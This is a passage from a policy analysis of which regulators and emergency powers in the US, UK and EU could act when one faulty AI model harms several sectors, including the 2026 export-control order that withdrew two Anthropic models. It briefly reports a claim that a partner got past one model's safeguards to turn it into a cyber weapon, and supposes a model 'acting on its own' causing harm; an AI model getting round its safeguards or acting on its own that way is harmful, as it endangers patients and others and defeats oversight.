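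Members of Congress have proposed replacements. A bill by Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to establish the root causes of incidents. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent board that could compel evidence. His board would be better placed to investigate failures that CISA contributed to. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

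## Which regulator acts when one model fails in many sectors?

Many regulators supervise the organisations that use AI models, but few supervise the companies that make them. A sectoral regulator, which oversees one industry, can make hospitals, banks or airlines stop using a product, but it usually cannot order the supplier of the underlying foundation model to fix the model.

This division usually makes sense. A device regulator holds the manufacturer responsible for every component, and a bank supervisor holds the bank responsible for its contractors, so a company the regulator already knows answers for the result. But it depends on the customer being able to check the component or switch to another. A hospital cannot inspect a foundation model in any depth, and a bank may have no substitute ready.

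The best figures on dependence on third-party AI come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The percentage does not show how many of those systems share a supplier. In the EU, third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the regulators' first annual report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), but that figure covers all technology, not just AI.

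Supervisors currently direct most of their questions to the organizations that use AI. In October 2026, American and European regulators were asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyber attacks, according to a Reuters report cited in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). A bank can describe its own systems and fallback plans, but it cannot know whether a hospital has just found a fault in the same model.

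### Who can act against whom

The United States has no single law governing AI, as Felt and Pan point out, and Britain also relies mainly on existing regulators. The table lists the main regulators that could claim authority to act.

| Field | United States | United Kingdom | Where the powers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Both can force a dangerous medical device off the market. A general-purpose model is not normally a medical device, even when a device depends on it. |
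| Banks | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and the FCA | All supervise banks. The American agencies can also examine some of the banks' service companies, and the British ones can oversee suppliers that the Treasury has designated. |
| Airlines | Federal Aviation Administration | Civil Aviation Authority | Both can stop unsafe flying, but neither supervises a general software company. |
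| Personal data | No general federal regulator | Information Commissioner's Office | The British regulator can act against a model supplier, but only over its use of personal data. |
| Business conduct | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Competition and Markets Authority | Both can investigate a model supplier, usually over months. The FTC's remit excludes banks and airlines. |
| Foreign access to technology | Commerce Department | Export control authorities | The American department has used this power against a model supplier, on national security grounds. |

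The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American bank agencies examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank did it itself. Congress was thinking of tasks such as bookkeeping and cheque processing. The Act would probably cover a payment-screening service, but it is less clear whether it covers the company whose model the service uses.

The FTC can reach AI developers directly, as its 2026 inquiry shows, but its main tool is a case against unfair or deceptive conduct. Such a case could punish a supplier that had lied about its testing, but it would be a poor way to get a model repaired within hours. The British AI Security Institute and the American AI standards centre understand the models better than any of these regulators, but neither has regulatory powers.

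### Bringing the suppliers under supervision

British and European financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising suppliers directly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk from shared suppliers in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that, without more direct oversight, dependence on a few of them could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament passed a law allowing this oversight in 2023, and the Treasury designated the first "critical third parties" in July 2026, nine years after the monitoring began.

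The UK's first four critical third parties (CTPs) were subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury has since added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these suppliers and can gather information, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The suppliers must also keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents.

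UK financial regulators' oversight of critical third parties covers only services that matter to the whole financial system. The regulators could therefore press a designated supplier about a failure in payments, but they would have no authority over its service to hospitals. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that this oversight is not the same as authorising a company, and that banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

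Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three EU financial authorities collect banks' registers of their technology contracts. They then assess how important each supplier is, which critical functions it supports and how easily customers could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical.

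These authorities can inspect a supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service. That threat works well over months of negotiation but badly in an emergency, because suspending the service would cause the harm the regulator wants to avoid. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control the EU has over American groups when it designates their European subsidiaries.

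Neither Britain nor the EU has designated a company whose main business is developing AI models. The nearest case is Google, which makes the Gemini models but was designated by both for its cloud business. Oversight might cover a model that banks rent through Google's cloud, if regulators count it among the critical services. In Britain, the Commons Treasury Committee recommended in 2026 that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The Treasury has so far acted only on the recommendation about cloud providers.

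European officials expect AI companies to come under EU financial oversight. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable (CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank thought it would happen eventually. Designating a developer would help the banks' supervisors, but it would not directly help a health regulator facing the same faulty model.

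Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could extend supervision beyond finance. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers tabled a clause on AI in October 2026 that could make a developer a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith, who opposes the clause, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies and order tests, with sanctions for those that refuse.

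Others expect much less from the clause. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it lets the government gather information after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what it would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller runs a company that monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government still has to fill in the details through consultation and secondary legislation. The clause therefore offers no reliable power for an emergency now.

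### Forums without powers

Regulators also coordinate through joint forums. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in 2020 with the competition, data protection and communications regulators, and the FCA joined a year later. They share research, plan joint work and have run a service that answered companies' questions about AI when several sets of rules applied. The forum could not settle a dispute between hospitals and banks, because it has no legal powers of its own and those four members did not include the MHRA or the Bank of England.

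The American councils have a similar weakness. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, brings together the main financial regulators and can place a large non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, but an AI developer is not ordinarily a financial company. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council sets common standards for bank examiners and coordinates their inspections of large technology suppliers. The FDA sits on neither council, so a warning about wrong doses would have to reach bank supervisors by some other route.

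### Many reports about one incident

American companies already report cyber incidents to many agencies. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, and seven more in proposed rules. The count is now three years old, so it describes the problem the government set out to fix but may not match current requirements.

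The deadlines differ too. Defence contractors with security clearance have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, and listed companies have four days to file a disclosure after determining that an incident matters to investors, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Banks have 36 hours to notify their supervisors. A hospital has up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient records. In the hypothetical emergency, these reports would reach different offices on different days.

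The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is supposed to let CISA see incidents across sectors. The final rule, still under White House review in November, will probably take effect in early 2027 and apply to most companies in 16 sectors, except small ones, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Since information technology is one of the sectors, a large model supplier would probably have to report too, along with its customers.

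CIRCIA may reduce the duplication. A company that has already reported to another agency could skip the CISA report if that agency has an agreement to share information with CISA. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The benefit depends on how many agencies sign agreements and how quickly they pass the reports on.

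The definition may also exclude AI faults. According to the National Law Review, the rule covers events that endanger systems or information "without lawful authority". An intruder's changes to a model clearly qualify. But a supplier may have had the authority to install its own faulty update, and a hospital's lawyers could reasonably conclude that nobody has to report it. PPD-41 has no such condition, so officials could treat the update as a significant cyber incident even though the victims had no duty to report it.

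CISA's new voluntary form has a related bias toward attacks. The agency added a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques so that it can connect incidents that look unrelated, MeriTalk reports. That should help it match two break-ins, but a hospital that reports wrong doses but no intruder would have no technique to enter.

### When two regulators want opposite things

Suppose engineers in the hypothetical emergency discover that the previous version of the model has the same fault, so restoring it would not help. The medicines regulator wants the model withdrawn at once because it is producing dangerous doses. The bank supervisor wants two more days because households are waiting for their wages and banks would screen payments much more slowly without the model.

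In Britain, the MHRA can stop the supply of the prescribing assistant without the Bank of England's consent, and hospitals would go back to paper. But its powers cover only the assistant, so the model would stay available to everyone else. The PRA can press the banks to keep payments moving, and banks are already expected under British rules to maintain important services through severe disruption. The PRA cannot make the supplier keep the model running, because the Treasury has not designated the company.

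If the supplier can disconnect the medical product and leave the banks connected, both regulators get what they want. This is the most likely outcome, since business customers usually have separate accounts. But separating customers can be difficult. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, demanded that Anthropic block foreign users from two of its models, and the company cut off everybody because it could not exclude only foreign users, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. The government had lifted the restrictions by July. An official can therefore cause a withdrawal in every sector at once, but in this case the official power concerned foreign access and had nothing to do with patients or payments.

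If the supplier can only shut the model off for all customers at once, the supplier decides whether to do so. Neither regulator can overrule the supplier or the other regulator. The company would weigh its contracts, reputation and legal liability. A cautious company would probably withdraw the model, because a death is easier to trace to the model than the effects of a late wage. That could be the right decision, but the company would have no duty to balance the two harms.

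British ministers could step in, but they would find it easier to delay the withdrawal than to hurry the banks. The MHRA is an agency of the health department, so the health secretary could ask it to wait. The PRA and the FCA make their supervisory decisions independently, and an agreement in COBR does not bind them.

The main difference in the United States is that the president has more influence over health and bank regulators than a British prime minister does. The FDA is part of the health department, and an executive order of February 2025 extended White House control over independent agencies, including the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. The FDA can order a recall of the prescribing assistant, and the bank agencies can instruct banks, but the supplier would again decide what to do about the model. The president could broker a common position among the regulators, but would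 need an emergency power to impose it on the supplier.

Keeping the model running could also be risky for the banks. If the fault corrupts records generally, two more days of screening could mean two more days of wrongly blocked or approved payments. To decide sensibly, regulators would need to know how many patients are at risk, the error rate in payments and how long a substitute would take to prepare. The MHRA would have the first figure and the banks' supervisors the other two, but no law requires either of them to combine the figures.

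### One regulator or many?

The best reason to keep specialised regulators is that a model's danger depends on how it is used. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for summarising meetings could kill people in a prescribing assistant. These regulators also know their sectors, and each can stop one use of a model without stopping the others.

A single regulator would more easily notice that several industries had reported the same fault. It could employ experts on AI models whom each sectoral regulator would otherwise have to recruit separately, and it would give the supplier one office to deal with. It could also decide between the competing needs of hospitals and banks if Parliament or Congress gave it that power.

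In Britain, Lord Birt has proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience with a wide remit, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. He argues that the Bill leaves out too much of the economy because it covers only 12 infrastructure sectors. Lord Holmes, who earlier proposed a single AI regulator, supports him. The government has so far rejected the single-regulator model. The same article says that DSIT, the technology department that proposed the Bill, no longer exists, and that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken it over. If so, Britain has lost the department with the most obvious claim to lead in an AI emergency, which strengthens the case for giving AI expertise a more permanent home.

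But if the regulators merged, someone inside the new body would still have to choose whether to put patients or payments first, possibly with less knowledge of either. Judging by the critical third parties regime, setting up the body would take years, and staff would spend part of that time reorganising. Strict rules on suppliers may also lead developers to delay or withhold models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU, though a delay does little harm if the model turns out to be faulty.

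A better division would put one regulator in charge of the model and leave each use of it to the regulator that knows that sector. The EU has partly done this by having its AI Office supervise the developers of general-purpose models. The model's regulator would need authority to demand a repair within hours, and a rule about whose objection can delay it. Without that rule, the new regulator would only add a third party to disputes between the MHRA and the PRA.

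## Which emergency powers could be used, and who holds them?

An emergency power is a legal power available only after a declared emergency or some other defined trigger. Each power belongs to a particular minister or department, so choosing which law to use often also determines who leads. In June 2026 the US government feared that people would misuse two AI models for cyber attacks, and it responded with export controls. The Commerce Secretary therefore signed the order, although PPD-41 gives his department no leading role in a cyber incident.

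### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not exclude only foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this effect a global kill switch.

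Commerce can use this kind of letter to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one. Just Security reports that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

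The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and turn the model into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Restricting only Fable would be hard to justify unless its safeguards were unusually weak, and Anthropic claims they were stronger than those of any earlier model.

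Commerce later let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners, Mayer Brown reports. On 30 June, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that the department had lifted the controls. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from every country. More fundamentally, export rules cover the "release" of technology, and someone who prompts Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department itself explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

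The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model by distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay counters that export rules already tolerate a similar risk in ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export.

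Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government: individual answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter targeted the models as a whole. Tech Policy Press similarly objects that officials were applying rules for separate transfers to a continuously available service. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

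In the hypothetical emergency, Commerce could use its export power quickly, but a faulty update that harms American patients has nothing to do with exports. The power would stop the model for Americans only if the supplier could not separate them from foreign users.

### The main American powers

The table compares export controls with the emergency laws that a president or department might use instead.

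| Power | Trigger | Holder | What it could compel | Time limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | The president, usually through the Treasury or Commerce | A halt to transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and records about them | One year, renewable | Does not fit a purely domestic failure |
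| Defense Production Act | A presidential finding that the step is necessary or appropriate for national defence | The president, who has delegated it to several departments | Priority for government orders, and information from industry | Most powers expire on a date that Congress keeps extending | Helps the government obtain a service, but is a poor tool for stopping one |
| Stafford Act | A governor's request, or an emergency for which the federal government is primarily responsible | The president, mainly through FEMA | Help from federal agencies | No fixed end | Gives no power over a supplier |
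| Section 706 of the Communications Act | A proclaimed war or threat of war. For radio, another national emergency is enough | The president | Closure or government control of communications facilities | For wire networks, six months after the war or threat ends | Predates the internet, and may not cover an AI service |
| Public health emergency | A disease, disorder or other public health emergency | The health secretary | Very little, since it mainly releases money and relaxes rules | 90 days, renewable | Gives no power over a software company |
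| CISA emergency directive | A substantial threat to a federal agency's information security | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Action by federal civilian agencies, such as disconnecting a product | Until CISA closes it | Does not bind private companies, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies |
| Export controls | A Commerce Department finding on national security or foreign policy grounds | The Commerce Secretary | A licence before technology reaches foreigners | No fixed end | May not cover remote use of a model |

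None of these laws lets an official simply order a supplier to restore an earlier version of its model.

CISA's directives come closest to dealing with a faulty product. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions. It could also order agencies to disconnect a compromised AI model. Private hospitals and banks could follow such an order, but they would not have to.

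The Stafford Act is more useful for organising the government than for controlling a company. Once the president declares an emergency, he can direct any federal agency to use its resources in the response, which the cyber coordination group cannot do. An AI failure could count as an emergency under the Act, but probably not as a "major disaster", a category that makes much more aid available. Major disasters are limited to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions from any cause.

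The health secretary also has to be careful about stretching a power. During Covid-19 the government banned many evictions under its power to stop the spread of disease, and the Supreme Court blocked the ban in 2021. A court might be equally sceptical of a health official who used disease-control law to restrict software.

### National emergencies and the tariff ruling

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can declare a national emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders therefore had no power under the Act to declare one over AI, as he did around the start of December 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), he wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him.

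A president's emergency declaration does little by itself. It lets him use powers in other laws, but he has to name the ones he is using. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision, so in practice Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The best-known of these laws is IEEPA. President Trump used it to impose tariffs, but in February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that it did not authorize them. The question was whether the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" (SCOTUSblog, 2026). In a part of the opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, he added that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to hand over decisions of such economic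 importance.

The ruling left in place the president's power to block foreign transactions, which the Act expressly grants. If a foreign government had tampered with the model, he could freeze that government's assets. But he would find it harder to argue that a law about foreign commerce lets him direct how an American company repairs a product for American hospitals.

IEEPA would also have been a poor basis for the order against Anthropic. It reaches further than export controls in one respect, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers, as Harvard Law Review explains. Using it would also probably put the Treasury's sanctions office in the lead, and that office has experience freezing assets but no role in running hospitals.

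### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies accept its contracts and fulfil them before other customers' orders. In an AI emergency, the government could use it to require a cloud company to run hospital systems first if computing capacity was short. A presidential order divides the power by type of resource, so the Commerce Department would hold it for computing and the health department for medical supplies. The Department of Homeland Security would normally decide whether a civilian programme qualified, so one response could involve all three departments.

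According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions could fit a shortage of computing power, but they are hard to apply to a faulty update, since the older version of a model is not scarce.

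Government lawyers might try to use the Act indirectly by ordering access to the previous version for hospitals. The supplier would then have to run it for them. This would probably be the quickest way to compel a partial fix, but it would be an untested use of the law. It also would not force the supplier to turn off the faulty version for anyone else.

In October 2023 Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering power to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful AI models. Trump revoked it in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to make the company remove safeguards from its models, and to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon later applied the label, which Rozenshtein calls legally dubious, and in June Anthropic was still fighting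 it in court. An agency could therefore use the Act to get safety information from a developer or to weaken the developer's safeguards.

The Defense Production Act's current authorisation is short. Most of the Act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Haynes Boone notes that agencies then could not issue new priority contracts. Congress later revived the powers and in December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the next stopgap law, moves the expiry date to 11 December. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September but does not mention this provision. The president used the Act for oil projects on 22 October,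 according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so it was evidently still in force.

In the same draft, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats has the same expiry date. If both laws lapsed during an AI emergency, the government would find it harder to secure computing, and companies would have less legal protection for sharing information about an attack.

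According to the Congressional Research Service, a House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies that the responsible official has formally declared. This would make the power harder to abuse, but the government would need a declaration before using it, even in the first hours of a failure whose cause was unknown. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August.

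### When the president has no statute

A president who found all of these laws inadequate might simply order the supplier to restore the old version. The main test of such an order comes from a 1952 case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Truman had told his Commerce Secretary to take over steel mills before a strike could interrupt supplies for the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power. Justice Robert Jackson, agreeing with the result, set out the framework that courts still use:

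- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the answer is uncertain and may depend on how urgent the circumstances are.
- His power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.

An order to repair an AI model would probably fall into the uncertain middle category, because Congress has passed no law on the subject. Government lawyers would point to the patients at risk. The supplier's lawyers would reply that Congress has written detailed emergency laws, none of which grants this power.

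Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. A court could take the bill as evidence that existing law did not already cover such use, though one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what Congress intends.

The supplier would probably comply with an order before challenging it in court. Anthropic complied within hours even though the order's legal basis was doubtful. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore be effective in an emergency, which is a good reason to worry about abuse.

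### The United Kingdom's broader power

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The Act defines an emergency mainly by its consequences, such as serious damage to human welfare, which can include loss of life and disruption to health services or the supply of money. The hypothetical emergency would probably qualify by hour 72, whether or not anyone had found the cause.

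The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can give any minister, or any other named person, the power to issue orders. Britain could therefore use Part 2 to give a coordinator that power. For example, the regulations could let the health secretary order the supplier's British subsidiary to disconnect a service or hand over information. Ministers could also requisition computing capacity.

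The safeguards are stricter than in most of the American laws:

- The need must be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to deal with it.
- The measures must be proportionate and cover no more of the country than necessary.
- They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.
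- They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or impose more than three months in prison for breaking them.

Ministers must normally consult the devolved governments before making regulations that affect them. Courts can also strike the regulations down.

No government has ever used Part 2, so officials would be using an untested power in their first major AI emergency. During Covid-19, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. A supplier based in California could ignore a British order if it had few staff or assets in Britain, but ministers could still instruct the hospitals and banks that used its model.

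Cyber law currently adds little to these powers. Regulations from 2018 let sectoral regulators enforce security duties on services such as energy and health care. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let a secretary of state direct regulated organisations to respond to threats to national security. The bill has not become law, and that power would be hard to use for an accidental fault.

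### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so the Commission would be the natural lead in dealing with a model's provider. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

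These are enforcement powers, so they do not depend on a declared emergency and have no fixed expiry date. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. But the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a serious, well-supported concern. Providers also have a right to respond before the Commission fines them. These steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they take time.

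Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt emergency economic measures proposed by the Commission without a vote in the European Parliament, as it did during the 2022 energy crisis. The Council could use the article to create new powers over an AI supplier, but 27 governments would need time to negotiate the text, and the article is meant for economic difficulties such as shortages.

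### New powers, or limits on the old ones?

Supporters of AI-specific powers argue that without them, officials will misuse laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to turn models on and off. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

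AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepts that states have a right to regulate AI companies, but the group helped draft an open letter asking the government to reconsider the order and return to a more transparent process.

The administration has favoured voluntary rules for everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory order against one company. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, and in September six companies signed a one-page accord on audits and internal controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

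*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, is more concerned about officials claiming too much power. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and warns that such alarm could make emergency declarations routine. It calls for legislators to define the trigger, scope and duration of these powers in advance. Neither public anxiety nor an AI company's internal warning that has not been independently checked should be enough to trigger them. The piece is mostly about state governors, several of whom lost some of their emergency powers after using them during Covid-19, but the argument applies equally well to a president.

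The case for new powers is stronger in the narrow situation where one supplier could stop a continuing harm but refuses, or cannot get its customers and regulators to agree. A law could let a named official order a repair or a short suspension, require independent technical evidence within days, and give the company quick access to a court. British ministers could already create a temporary version of this power under Part 2.

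The June order is good evidence for those who fear abuse. The facts were in dispute, the government was already in conflict with the company, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the result. But the order also shows that refusing to create new powers does not prevent abuse, because Commerce already had a power it could use in secret. A new American law would therefore help only if Congress also limited the use of export letters against AI services. Otherwise a president could choose whichever law had fewer safeguards, and so which department would lead.

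## When should the military or the intelligence agencies lead?

In the hypothetical emergency, the military and the intelligence agencies first have a case for leading at about hour 24, when investigators find traces of an intruder at the supplier. Nobody knows yet whether the intruder caused the faulty update. Unlike floods, AI shocks would often raise this question, because tampering, a coding error and a model acting on its own can all produce the same wrong doses.

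The security agencies also have people and information that civilian agencies lack. In the United States, the NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it could learn of a plot that left no trace on the supplier's servers. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has a unit of about 2,000 people in 39 teams that counters foreign hackers, according to a military press release, DVIDS's *Cyber National Mission Force conducts change of command* (2026).

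The military may also be a victim, as in the invented case. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The supplier might therefore need the Pentagon's consent to restore the old version at the depots, even if an ordinary bug caused the problem. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include both malfunctions and attacks, but its public text does not assign that work to anyone. A classified annex, due in early September 2026, may do so.

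### Why soldiers usually work for a civilian lead

In emergencies at home, the American and British armed forces normally support a civilian lead. Ministers and civilian officials are accountable for decisions about hospitals and banks, and soldiers train for other work. Civilian leadership also makes it harder for a government to use troops to coerce its own citizens.

Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010), American military help starts when a civil authority asks for it, or when the president or the Secretary of Defense orders it. The lead federal agency usually sends the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). The Pentagon then considers whether the task is legal and appropriate, whether it might involve lethal force, how risky it is for the troops, what it costs, and whether it would weaken the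 military's readiness for its main work. The troops stay under military command, so a civilian lead can ask for a cyber team but cannot give it orders.

This procedure works best with one lead agency. In the hypothetical emergency, CISA, the health department and the Treasury could each ask for the same specialists. The Pentagon would have to choose among them, and might refuse them all because it needed the specialists for its own depots.

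When lives are at risk and there is no time to get approval, a local military commander can respond immediately to a civil authority's request for help. The commander must review the need for help within 72 hours and cannot use this authority to compel civilians to do anything. For example, a nearby base could lend medics to a hospital using paper records, but could not order the hospital to switch off its software.

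Help from the Pentagon's intelligence units, including the NSA, falls under separate rules. A hospital that wanted both medics and NSA analysts would therefore need two kinds of permission. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon clarify who does what in a domestic cyber incident. Later guidance may have settled some of these questions.

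Britain's rules, known as military aid to the civil authorities, are similar. A department or local authority has to show that it lacks the capability it needs, or cannot get it in time, and that other options such as commercial suppliers would not meet the need. Defence ministers normally have to approve the request, though a commander can act without their approval if lives are in immediate danger. The troops remain under military command and ordinarily have no more legal power than other citizens.

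British police have also handed control to the military for a single task. After gunmen killed a hostage during the Iranian Embassy siege in London in 1980, the police signed a note passing control to the army's special forces. The soldiers stormed the building and returned control to the police as soon as the operation ended, less than an hour after the hand-over.

### When the security agencies can give orders

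The military leads when defending its own networks or repelling an armed attack on the country. A cyber attack that killed patients might count as an armed attack, but no treaty sets the threshold.

The NSA's director can also issue an emergency directive to any agency that runs a national security system, including systems that contractors operate for the agency. A 2022 memorandum granted this power, and the White House renewed it in June 2026 when it replaced that memorandum. He needs only a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk that seriously endangers such systems, so he could tell agencies to disconnect a faulty model without first proving an attack. But his directives do not reach hospitals, banks or the model supplier's other customers.

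The same general, Joshua Rudd, leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The arrangement dates from 2010 and was supposed to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*. Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has the systems and tools to work alone. Rudd told senators that the arrangement provides unity of command, which would be useful against an intruder still inside a network. It also means that the official who assesses whether a foreign government is responsible for an attack commands the forces that might strike back.

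The NSA's internal responsibilities are also changing. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported from unnamed sources that the agency was creating separate centres for cybersecurity and AI, and that it was unclear how this would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command. Responsibility for a tampered AI model could fall to either centre.

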